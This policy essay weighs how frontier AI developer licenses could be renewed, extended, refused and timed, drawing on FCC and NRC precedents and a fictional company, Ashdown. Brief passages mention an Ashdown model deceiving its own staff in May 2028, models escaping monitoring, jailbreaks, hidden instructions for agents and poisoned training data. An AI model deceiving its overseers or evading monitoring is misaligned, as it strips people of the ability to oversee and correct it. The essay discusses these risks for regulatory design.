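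AI developers change their models too quickly for a regulator to wait for the scheduled renewal whenever it has a concern. But the law could allow extra reviews only after listed events, such as the release of a new leading model or a critical safety incident. Suppose Ashdown's chief executive criticizes the president in October 2027, nearly a year before the company must apply for renewal. With a power like the FCC's, the regulator could open an investigation and demand an application within 30 days. If the law listed triggers, the regulator would have to identify one that had occurred. The list would need precise wording, since a trigger such as "changed circumstances" would give the regulator nearly unlimited discretion again. If a real danger arose without a trigger, the regulator could still suspend the license, but it would have to justify the suspension.

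Written criteria only partly protect a licensee from a punitive review. A safety law could specify the harms that matter, the tests a developer must run and the security it must maintain, and it could forbid the regulator to consider the political views in a company's statements or its models' outputs. That would rule out much of what Carr wanted to examine at ABC. But AI safety tests often produce ambiguous results, so an official could apply neutral criteria harshly to one company and generously to another. Publishing the reasons for every decision would make such differences easier to detect.

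Insulating the decision-makers is harder. The FCC has five commissioner seats, but two were vacant in 2026, and Gomez's objections could not stop the order. AliKhan wrote that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric "as his marching orders". The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give the official in charge even less independence from the president, since the Secretary of Commerce would appoint that official. One improvement would be to allow an unscheduled review only after an independent assessor had reported a problem, although an assessor licensed by the same official might also feel pressure. Alternatively, the law could require a commission to vote publicly on each unscheduled review.

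A public vote by the commissioners could also bring the case to court sooner. In an unrelated case, the D.C. Circuit (2026) noted that an appeal from an order of the FCC's Media Bureau is "incurably premature" while the full commission is still considering a request to review that order. Letting a bureau decide first can therefore spare commissioners a vote and delay an ordinary appeal.

Both the licensee and the regulator should have deadlines. ABC's stations had 30 days to prepare applications that, according to the complaint, ordinarily take months, yet the companies feared the FCC could prolong the proceedings for years. An AI law could guarantee the licensee several months to apply and require the regulator to decide by a set date. It would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses that date.

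ABC's experience with the courts was fairly good. On the day the companies sued, Judge AliKhan told the FCC to notify her if it ordered a hearing on the licenses. Two days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, she arranged for the parties to appear in court on the next business day after any such order. She ruled on the injunction 99 days after the companies sued.

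But nearly seven months passed between the FCC's order and the ruling, longer than Ashdown takes to replace its leading model. The FCC had also argued that only an appeals court could hear the dispute, and only after a final order. An appeal could revive that argument. Congress could settle the question for AI by letting a developer challenge an unscheduled review as soon as the regulator announced it.

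The calendar, the deadlines and the right to go to court would be the easiest of these safeguards to transfer to AI, because a judge can check dates and triggers without deciding whether a model is safe.

### A weaker First Amendment defense

AI developers might find it harder than ABC to win a retaliation case. Television programs are plainly protected speech, but it is less clear that a model's answers count as its developer's own speech. The president also publicly tied his threats to ABC's programs, whereas a safety review would usually concern risks such as a model helping people build weapons or being stolen.

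A developer would still have a strong claim if officials punished it for criticizing the government or demanded that its models express different political opinions. Its position would be better than ABC's in one respect, because the FCC defended its oversight partly by arguing that broadcasters get valuable public airwaves for free, and an AI license would provide no such benefit.

The main difficulty would be proving the motive. Carr told the *Financial Times* in May, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should", a remark that ABC and Disney quoted in their complaint. A more discreet AI regulator could point to Ashdown's real but inconclusive test results, and Ashdown would struggle to show that they were not the reason for the review. Ashdown might then have to argue that the regulator had broken the licensing law, for example by opening a review without a listed trigger. Precise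 limits in the statute would therefore matter even more to an AI developer than to a broadcaster.

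## What happens if a license runs out before a decision, or renewal is refused?

In the United States, a license normally continues if the regulator has not finished its review by the end date. This rule, called timely renewal, protects the holder from a slow or hostile agency, but it also means a slow review can extend a two-year license indefinitely. If the regulator refuses renewal, an AI developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

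### How a license outlives its end date

The general rule is the continuation clause in section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act. In the National Archives text, it covers a license only if the holder applies on time, the application is sufficient under the agency's rules, and the license is for "an activity of a continuing nature".

The third condition, that the licensed activity be a continuing one, excludes some licenses. In *Miami Mds Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), companies argued that their construction permits had continued automatically after FCC staff refused them more time. The D.C. Circuit held that building a station was not a continuing activity. A license for a single AI training run might also be excluded, since the run has a natural end, but a license to offer models to customers would probably qualify.

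Broadcasters have their own clause in the U.S. Code, *47 U.S.C.A. § 307*, which requires the FCC to keep a license in effect during any hearing, final decision and rehearing. Congress extended the clause to court proceedings in 2004, so a station that loses at the FCC can stay on the air while it appeals.

The eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application* (10 CFR 2.109) requires many NRC licensees to file only 30 days before expiry, but nuclear power plant licensees must file five years before. The NRC said in 1991 that a technical review would take about two years and a hearing could add another year or more. It first proposed a three-year deadline, then chose five years to match the existing deadline for owners to submit decommissioning plans.

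NRC staff decide whether an application is sufficient, and opponents cannot litigate that decision. The owner must submit all the required reports and analyses, but it can keep operating even if they later need more work. One commenter feared that owners would abuse this, and the NRC replied that its detailed application requirements should prevent abuse. Even under such requirements, an AI developer could file a complete safety case for a model it was about to replace.

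### A television station and two reactors

Chronicle Broadcasting applied on September 1, 1968, to renew its license for KRON-TV in San Francisco, which was due to expire on December 1. The FCC ordered a hearing in March 1969, its examiner ruled for the station in March 1971, and the commission renewed the license on May 9, 1973. By then KRON had broadcast for almost four and a half years on an expired license, longer than a three-year term.

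The Committee for Open Media, a citizens' group, argued that KRON should have applied again in 1971, when an ordinary three-year renewal would have run out. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Committee for Open Media v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), holding that the three-year maximum limited only the licenses that the FCC could grant. Congress had put no time limit on the extension.

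The FCC accepted no rival applications once a renewal hearing had begun, so the delay protected KRON from competition for six years. The judges saw the need for a cutoff, since a hearing open to every newcomer might never end, but they were uneasy that viewers could lose the benefit of competition for so long. They left the issue open because no rival had applied.

The FCC could at least consider events after 1968, and members of the public could complain or ask to join the hearing at any time. The agency admitted that its procedure might make it harder for viewers to examine a station's recent record, and it began requiring stations in KRON's position to file up-to-date information about their programs.

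The review of Indian Point, a nuclear plant 24 miles north of New York City, took more than twice as long. Its owner, Entergy, applied in April 2007 to run two reactors for another 20 years. According to the NRC (2018), their licenses were originally due to end on September 28, 2013, and December 12, 2015, but the agency did not renew them until September 17, 2018. By then, one license had run almost five years past its end date and the other almost three.

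NRC staff published their main safety report in 2009, about as quickly as the agency had predicted in 1991. But the NRC's *Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc* (2018) lists supplements to that report in 2011, 2015 and 2018, and two more to the environmental study. The safety supplements were partly to cover Entergy's yearly updates. A slow review has to be updated as facts change, which can slow it further. Shortly before the first license expired, Power Magazine reported that the NRC had already modified it to assure safe operation in the meantime.

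### When the review is slower than the term

Five extra years would add an eighth to a reactor's 40-year license, but two and a half full terms to a two-year AI license. Ashdown AI, the invented company from earlier examples, must apply for renewal six months before its license expires on March 1, 2029. The table shows how long it would operate on an expired license if its review took as long as some real ones.

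| Length of review | Decision | Time on an expired license | New leading models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, as planned | March 2029 | None | 0 |
| 12 months, the NRC's present target | September 2029 | 6 months | 1 |
| 4 years 8 months, as for KRON | May 2033 | 4 years 2 months | 9 |
| 11 years 5 months, as for Indian Point | February 2040 | Almost 11 years | 22 |

If the review takes more than 30 months, Ashdown operates longer under the extension than under the original license. Its license is then open-ended in practice, because until the review ends, the regulator can stop Ashdown only by suspending or revoking the license.

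A license under endless review still differs from an open-ended one, because the regulator could refuse renewal at any time and Ashdown might bear the burden of proof. Such a review can therefore give the public little protection and the developer little security. ABC's experience in 2026 suggests that a hostile official could exploit that uncertainty.

### Deadlines, short extensions and lapse

A deadline can prevent this only if it covers the whole process. In an executive order, the White House (2025) told the NRC to set a one-year limit on final decisions about keeping existing reactors running, and to enforce it by capping the fees the agency could charge. The NRC has capped its fees and adopted a 12-month target for renewals, but it counts only the time from accepting an application to the final safety evaluation. It has left binding deadlines for final decisions to a later rule.

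The gap between the evaluation and the decision can be long. The NRC finished its safety evaluation of Diablo Canyon in California in June 2025 but renewed the licenses only in April 2026. The California Governor's Office (2026) reported that the last state permits were issued in February. Hearings can add to the delay. In March, the NRC (2026) proposed a faster hearing schedule that would cover reactor renewals. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* reports that the agency wants to resolve evidentiary hearings within a few months.

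Fee caps give an agency a reason to decide quickly, but they do not determine what happens to a license if the agency is late. Courts may not help much. According to a case note in the U.S. Code, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1988 on a television license renewal that had taken five years. The court called the delay undesirably long but declined to order the FCC to decide. A law could instead treat a missed deadline as approval, but then an overworked regulator would renew licenses without judging the evidence.

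Congress could also replace the indefinite extension with a short one, perhaps 90 days, which the regulator could repeat only by publishing its reasons. Until it decided, the regulator could require closer monitoring or forbid new leading models. The FCC's shortened renewals also postpone a final judgment, but the FCC grants them after reaching a decision, whereas these extensions would apply before one.

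A short limit on a license needs explicit wording to prevent extensions. In 1955 the Interstate Commerce Commission gave a shipping company, Pan-Atlantic, temporary authority to run a service while it sought a permanent certificate. The law capped such authority at 180 days, but the service had lasted more than two years by the time the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on it in 1957. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act allowed the agency to extend the authority until it had decided on the certificate, so that a company would not have to stop a continuing business only to restart it after the hearing. Three justices dissented, arguing that the ruling made the limit "meaningless" and removed the pressure on the agency to finish.

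Letting the license lapse on its end date would avoid these problems, but it would punish the developer for the regulator's delay, and a hostile official could close a company by doing nothing. In 1946, Congress wanted to prevent this. Representative Francis Walter, in a speech that the D.C. Circuit quoted in the KRON case, called the threat "disastrous, arbitrary, and irremediable administrative action".

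Letting a license lapse is easier to justify when the holder itself applies late, but the NRC has made an exception even then. Pacific Gas & Electric, which owns the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, had withdrawn an earlier renewal application because it did not expect California to need the plant (Federal Register, 2023). The state changed course in 2022, too late for the company to apply five years before the licenses expired in November 2024 and August 2025 (World Nuclear News, *Regulatory progress for continued operation of Diablo Canyon*). The NRC (2023) granted an exemption that let the plant keep running during the review, citing threats to the reliability of California's electricity supply.

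For AI, the best compromise may be to treat a company's delay differently from a regulator's. If Ashdown applied late, its license would end after a short period for customers to leave. If the regulator was late, Ashdown could keep offering its existing models for a limited time but could not release new ones. Ashdown would still miss one leading model release for every six months of delay, so it would need a quick way to challenge the regulator in court.

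### What a refusal would stop

If the regulator refused to renew Ashdown's license, the company could quickly cut off access to models on its own servers. Inspectors could check that it had done so by trying to use the service. A government can already force such a cutoff without a licensing law, as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic showed. If cloud companies also hosted Ashdown's models, a cutoff order would have to cover them too.

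No order to Ashdown could recall weights that people had already downloaded. The company would have to stop distributing them, but anyone with a copy could keep running, modifying and sharing it. Refusal might increase the risk if Ashdown stopped warning users about newly discovered flaws. A regulator therefore has to decide before release whether a downloadable model is safe enough to remain available permanently. At renewal, the regulator can only influence what the company releases next.

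Refusing renewal stops internal use only if the license covers it. If the license covered only release to third parties, a developer that lost it could still use its models to write software or help design a successor. This would be a serious gap if the regulator had refused renewal because a model deceived the company's own staff, as one did at Ashdown in May 2028. The regulator would need separate powers to stop internal use and further training.

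The regulator would also have to decide what Ashdown should do with the weights. Deleting every copy would prevent theft, but researchers might need one to find out what went wrong. If Ashdown kept the weights, it would have to guard them after losing much of its income. Nuclear plants have a similar problem with used fuel. Under the agreement to close Indian Point, Entergy had to move a set number of fuel rods each year from pools to safer dry storage, according to Scenic Hudson's *Entergy to Close Indian Point Nuclear Plant in Landmark Agreement*. An AI law could keep a developer's security and reporting duties in force after its permission to operate ended.

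### Time to wind down

Customers who depend on a model may need time to replace it. The parties negotiated a long wind-down for Indian Point while its renewal was still under review. In January 2017 New York State agreed to drop its legal challenges and support renewal, and Entergy agreed to close the reactors in 2020 and 2021. Entergy said it was leaving the business because of low electricity prices, so the legal pressure may not have been decisive.

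The agreement allowed up to four more years of operation, but only with the state's approval and only because of war, a sudden rise in electricity demand or a sudden shortage of supply. Entergy asked the NRC for a shorter renewal to match the agreement. The second reactor's license ran until April 30, 2025, four years after its planned closing date. Listing the acceptable reasons in advance makes it harder to keep postponing a closure for convenience.

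An AI wind-down could be much shorter, since nobody has to build a replacement power plant. Ashdown might have to immediately stop taking new customers and training new models, but could serve most existing customers for 90 days and hospitals for a year. This would be reasonable if the evidence about its models was inconclusive. If the regulator had found an imminent danger, it would need to cut off most users at once and allow exceptions only where a sudden loss of service would itself endanger people.

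A regulator could require a shutdown plan with every renewal application, just as reactor owners prepare for decommissioning before their licenses end. Ashdown would list everyone who held copies of its weights, the customers who could not safely lose service, and the suppliers those customers could switch to. Customers would then have a plan before the regulator decided on renewal.

### Is refusal a credible threat?

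A developer may not fear refusal if refusing to renew its license would cause too much disruption. Diablo Canyon supplied about 10 percent of California's electricity in 2024, and the NRC waived its filing deadline to keep the plant running. The judges in the KRON case recognized the same pressure on the FCC, which must choose between the existing station and nothing when no rival has applied, and may decide that "minimal service is to be preferred to no service at all".

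Suppose closing Ashdown would cost its customers $20 billion, while a flaw in its monitoring creates an expected harm of $6 billion. Fixing the flaw would cost Ashdown $1 billion. A regulator that could only renew or refuse would renew, because refusal would do more harm than the flaw. If Ashdown knew this, it would have no financial reason to fix it.

A partial renewal could change Ashdown's decision. The regulator could let Ashdown keep serving customers but block its next model until it fixed the flaw. If the delay would cost customers $2 billion and Ashdown $3 billion, the regulator could credibly threaten to impose it, and Ashdown would save money by paying for the repair. Other conditions could bar new customers, forbid downloads or limit the most dangerous uses.

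Partial renewal works less well when the danger comes from a model that hospitals or banks already rely on. Blocking the next model would leave that danger in place and might delay a safer replacement. The regulator would have to reduce customers' dependence beforehand, for example by requiring hospitals to keep a second supplier ready.

Milder penalties are also easier to misuse for political ends, so a law that allowed partial renewal would need to tie each condition to a specific safety problem and lift it once the company had solved that problem.

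## How long should a license last when models are replaced within months?

At OpenAI's pace in the second half of 2026, a two-year license would outlast about 11 leading models. A license that expired with each model would keep developers and regulators in almost constant review. A law could instead require a review whenever a model's abilities jump, but the tests that would detect a jump go out of date too.

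### How often developers replace their leading models

Model turnover, the rate at which a developer replaces or substantially changes its leading models, varies widely. OpenAI dates GPT-5.6 to July 9, 2026, and GPT-6 Astra to September 3. It released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls its "new frontier model", on November 17, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Google DeepMind took longer, about eight months, to go from Gemini 2.5 Pro, first released in March 2025, to Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to November 18 of that year.

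| Company | Earlier model | Next leading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 56 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 75 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 2.5 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Almost 8 months |

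Four gaps are a small sample, and Google's comes from 2025, so it doesn't show the company's pace in 2026. But they suggest that the same license term would cover more models at some companies than at others. Two years would cover about three leading models at Google's 2025 pace and 11 at OpenAI's recent pace. Ashdown AI, the invented company that releases a leading model every March and September, is slower than OpenAI or Anthropic.

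Counting only leading models also leaves out most releases. Between the two Astra models, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* also lists GPT-6 Cyber, a version for cybersecurity. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI advertised it as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. A cheaper model may do nothing new, but it lets more people afford what the best model can do, so a law that licensed each model could not simply ignore it.

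### How much could change during one term?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the task length at which a model has a 50 percent chance of success (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). It measures task length by how long human experts take, using a set of tasks mostly in software, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

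If that trend continued, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over a license of *t* months. The table extrapolates from METR's estimate and is not a forecast by METR.

| Length of term | Growth in time horizon | Task length, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3 times | 86 hours, or about two working weeks |
| 1 year | 10 times | 270 hours, or about seven working weeks |
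| 2 years | 100 times | 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work |

On these figures, if a regulator grants a two-year license based on tests of a model that can do three days' work, it might be supervising one that can do more than a year's work by the time the license expires.

The longer the license term, the more the projected growth depends on the exact doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent change in either direction would still put two-year growth anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold. METR's own revisions have been larger. When it updated its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons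 1.1*. That revision would raise two-year growth from about 22-fold to 48-fold.

Growth could also slow during a two-year license. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted a slowdown that year or the next, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, took up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November estimate still implied tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then.

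The time horizon trend mainly covers work that a computer can check, and models are weaker at tasks that require judgment, so a hundredfold longer time horizon would not make a model a hundred times as dangerous. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

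### What goes out of date

The most obvious problem is that one model's test results may not hold for the next. A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it fails a hard test, but if the next model passes, the developer loses that argument and needs a harder test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that the tasks could hardly distinguish between the best models. METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

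According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, developers justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk cannot exceed a certain level, and they are running out of tests that could support this. A safety case that was sound when Ashdown received its license might therefore be impossible to repeat for a model released a year later, even if that model were safe.

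Safeguards can fail without anyone changing them, because developers test their filters against known attacks and attackers then invent new ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe users who trick a model into ignoring its rules, web pages that contain hidden instructions for AI agents, and malicious training data that takes effect only after a later event. They conclude that no model is safe in itself and that a widely used one needs continuous monitoring.

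People also learn more about how a model can be misused while the model itself stays the same. Some models reliably do better on many tasks when given more computing time to work on them, so an unchanged model can become more capable as computing gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one problem. A regulator that tested one copy of a small model with a modest computing budget might not learn what the whole group could do.

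Finally, the developer changes the model itself, by training a successor or training the existing one further, and this is the only change that appears on a release calendar.

### Licensing the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies instead of models depends partly on this turnover. They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker. A failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A drug that has already shipped usually can't become riskier because of something its maker does, so regulators approve the drug.

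A review of any single model would miss some risks. A foreign government might steal an important training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might also have a powerful agent that contains little information about biological weapons and a weaker model that contains a lot, and the two could be dangerous together. A review of the company could examine its security, staff vetting and internal use of models.

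One proposal would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. The figure is only an example, but its proponents expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a technical one because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Legislators would also find it easier to understand.

The same reasoning supports a longer term for a developer license than for approval of a model. Ashdown's security department and chain of command might be much the same after a year, while its leading model would be two generations newer. A one- or two-year term could work for the company-wide part of a review if the law set a separate, shorter limit on the age of test results.

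A developer license has weaknesses too. A company with good procedures can still release a dangerous model, and a regulator that can act only against the company's license may hesitate to take such a drastic step over one product. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements should still apply to models, as part of a broader review of the company.

### Letting small changes through

Whatever it licenses, a regulator needs a way to ignore trivial changes. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for products without significant capability gains, which would keep minor updates out of the queue. But the group's brief does not define "significant", and a developer would have good reason to call every upgrade insignificant.

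The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more exact method for medical devices that use AI. In December 2022 Congress let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in an application to sell a device. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. FDA guidance from December 2024 asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes;
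- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that each change must achieve;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as accuracy stays above a set level on a separate collection of scans. If a retrained version falls short, the company can't release it under the plan. Using the software to look for tumors would be a new purpose and require a new application.

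Ashdown could use a similar plan for updates that made a model faster, cheaper or better at languages it already knew. The plan would specify the safety tests each update had to pass and the increase in ability that would end automatic approval. The method suits a frontier model less well than a stroke detector, which has one purpose against which the FDA can judge each change. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not know which new abilities an update will produce, so a plan can't approve them in advance.

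### Four designs on one release schedule

Suppose Ashdown adds a smaller update halfway between its March and September releases. In two of its eight releases, the model's abilities jump enough to concern the regulator. One of these jumps comes from an update in which Ashdown gives an existing model more reinforcement learning.

| Date | Release | Capability jump? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Model 1 | Starting point |
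| June 2027 | Update to Model 1 | No |
| September 2027 | Model 2 | Yes |
| December 2027 | Update to Model 2 | No |
| March 2028 | Model 3 | No |
| June 2028 | Update to Model 3 | Yes |
| September 2028 | Model 4 | No |
| December 2028 | Update to Model 4 | No |

The regulator could use any of four designs:

1. Each numbered model needs its own license, which also covers its update.
2. Ashdown holds a developer license that lasts two years.
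3. Ashdown holds an open-ended developer license, and the regulator reviews it at each capability jump.
4. Ashdown's developer license expires after one year or at a capability jump, whichever comes first, and each renewal starts a new year.

Under every design, the regulator reviews Model 1 in March 2027 and finishes each later review on the day of the release or expiry that requires it. The count stops just before March 1, 2029, when the two-year license expires. A month counts as unreviewed change if Ashdown's newest model differs from the last one the regulator reviewed. The last two columns count only the months after a jump that the regulator has not yet reviewed.

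| Design | Reviews | Months of unreviewed change | Months with an unreviewed jump | The same, if screening misses the June 2028 jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License per model | 4 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-year developer license | 1 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Open-ended, with review at jumps | 3 | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| One year or a jump, whichever comes first | 3 | 15 | 0 | 3 |

Licensing each model separately requires the most reviews, but the June 2028 jump in abilities still goes unreviewed because Ashdown calls that release an update. ControlAI's rule would trigger a review if somebody noticed that the model's abilities had grown significantly. The regulator would then carry out five reviews, covering every jump.

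Shortening the fixed term to one year would reduce the months with an unreviewed jump only from 18 to 15. The regulator would review Ashdown again in March 2028, six months after the first jump and three months before the second. A six-month term would reduce the unreviewed months to three, but would require as many reviews as a license per model.

The open-ended license and the license that ends at a date or a jump give identical results unless the regulator misses a jump. If nobody noticed the June 2028 jump, the open-ended license would continue without review for at least nine months, whereas the other license would expire in September 2028. The expiry would help only if a full review found what a quicker screening test had missed.

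The expiry date also protects against a developer that hides a jump. Under the open-ended license, Ashdown would gain by keeping quiet. Under the fixed-term license, it would gain at most a year before it had to apply again, and it would risk losing its license for hiding the jump.

These counts depend on an invented schedule. They leave out older models that customers still use and powerful models that Ashdown uses internally before release. A law could cover internal use by requiring the review before Ashdown's staff start using a model in their work, which would move each review weeks or months earlier.

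### How would a regulator recognize a jump?

A legislature would first have to decide how large a jump in capability should trigger a review. On METR's trend, a tenfold increase in time horizon takes about a year and a threefold increase about six months, so a threefold trigger would require a review of nearly every leading model Ashdown released. If progress slowed until time horizons doubled every seven months, a tenfold increase would take almost two years, and reviews would become less frequent without a change in the law. This is the main advantage of a capability trigger over a fixed date.

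Training compute would be the easiest trigger to write into law, but some of Anthropic's best models fall below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan credited better algorithms in a December 2026 response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A LessWrong user pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold. A compute trigger could therefore cover the largest models and miss smaller ones that were nearly as good.

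Ball and Ramakrishnan made a similar argument in 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at coding and math but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and developers would have reason to choose whichever counting method kept them just below the threshold.

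Pachocki had proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. Under his proposal, AI companies would agree on common limits and would wait to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, but it does not capture what a model learns afterward through reinforcement learning.

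In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A trigger based on loss would have missed improvements like these, as it would miss Ashdown's jump of June 2028. Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could also push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

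Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because they measure it on different text and divide that text into units differently, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A regulator could still compare a company's new model with its previous one. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A sudden fall in loss could at least alert the regulator to a much stronger model before its developer had finished training it.

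Testing the finished model would measure its ability most directly, but the tests may be too imprecise to detect a jump in ability. METR's revised estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon was 5 hours and 20 minutes, and its best estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice as long. Yet the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours, almost the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5. If the law had required a review whenever the time horizon doubled, Anthropic and the regulator could have argued either way about whether one was due. Any rule based on capabilities needs accurate evaluations, as Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, pointed out in a call for better ones.

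Capability triggers can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous properties if they would bring it under regulation. The risk is smaller for a company that already holds a developer license, because the regulator can require the tests and run its own. An expiry date also weakens the incentive to avoid testing, since the company will face a review even if it finds nothing.

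Several imperfect measures would probably work better than one. Anthropic proposes judging models by their final abilities, by how well they can escape monitoring, and by how much they contribute to building their successors. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A sharp rise in AI-led research could trigger a review even if the company had released nothing. Anthropic would be subject to any such rule, so a legislature shouldn't adopt its list as is. Outside evaluators could check these measures during the license term.

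### The costs of frequent review

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that five to ten American companies develop frontier AI. If ten companies matched OpenAI's recent pace, they would release about 56 leading models a year. If each review took ten specialists three months, licensing every model would require about 140 specialists, while licensing each developer for two years would require about 13. A three-month review would also take longer than either of the recent gaps between OpenAI's releases, so a company might have a successor ready before it had permission to release the original.

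A regulator could review new models faster if its reviewers already knew the company's systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators embedded in AI companies. Evaluators embedded at Ashdown could get to know its systems, but they might also grow too close to the company, so a regulator would need to rotate them or have others check their work. Models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations, so AI may not relieve the shortage of specialists soon.

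Even reviewers with good access may not reach a clear answer. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A licensing law could give the regulator the right to see everything, but the public might still be unable to check whether a renewal was justified.

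Frequent reviews can also turn into rubber-stamping. Officials who must approve a model every week have little time to question each one, and a developer may learn to submit the same acceptable safety case each time. This is a reason for fewer, deeper reviews. A regulator could approve most small updates under a pre-agreed plan, then choose a few at random for a full examination. Ashdown would not know in advance which ones, so it would have to prepare every update properly.

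Short terms could discourage investment. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Lenders might hesitate to finance a data center for a company that could lose its license within months. If each review carried an independent 5 percent risk of refusal, a company reviewed every two years would have a 90 percent chance of keeping its license for four years, compared with 66 percent for a company reviewed every six months.

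That calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because the risks at successive reviews are not independent. A company that passes one review and changes little is likely to pass the next. Lenders would also care about the consequences of a refusal. If it delayed Ashdown's next model but let the company keep selling the current one, Ashdown could still pay its debts. A data center can also serve other customers. Frequent reviews with limited consequences might therefore worry investors less than a rare review that could close the company.

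The cost of reviews would fall most heavily on small developers. A $20 million annual review bill would equal 0.05 percent of Anthropic's compute spending at its recent annual rate, but 10 percent of a startup's $200 million budget. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a related objection to a bill drafted by Anthropic, arguing that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that he said in late November that such a cutoff could favor better-funded companies. It put leading models at around 10^27 operations, 100 times the threshold.

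A spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would exempt that startup and let the regulator concentrate on the largest companies. If training became cheaper, though, an exempt company could build a dangerous model. A legislature could let the regulator extend licensing to a smaller developer whose model matched one that had already required a review, and could pay for that developer's first review. But the regulator would then have to test models from companies it did not license, using the same imprecise tests.
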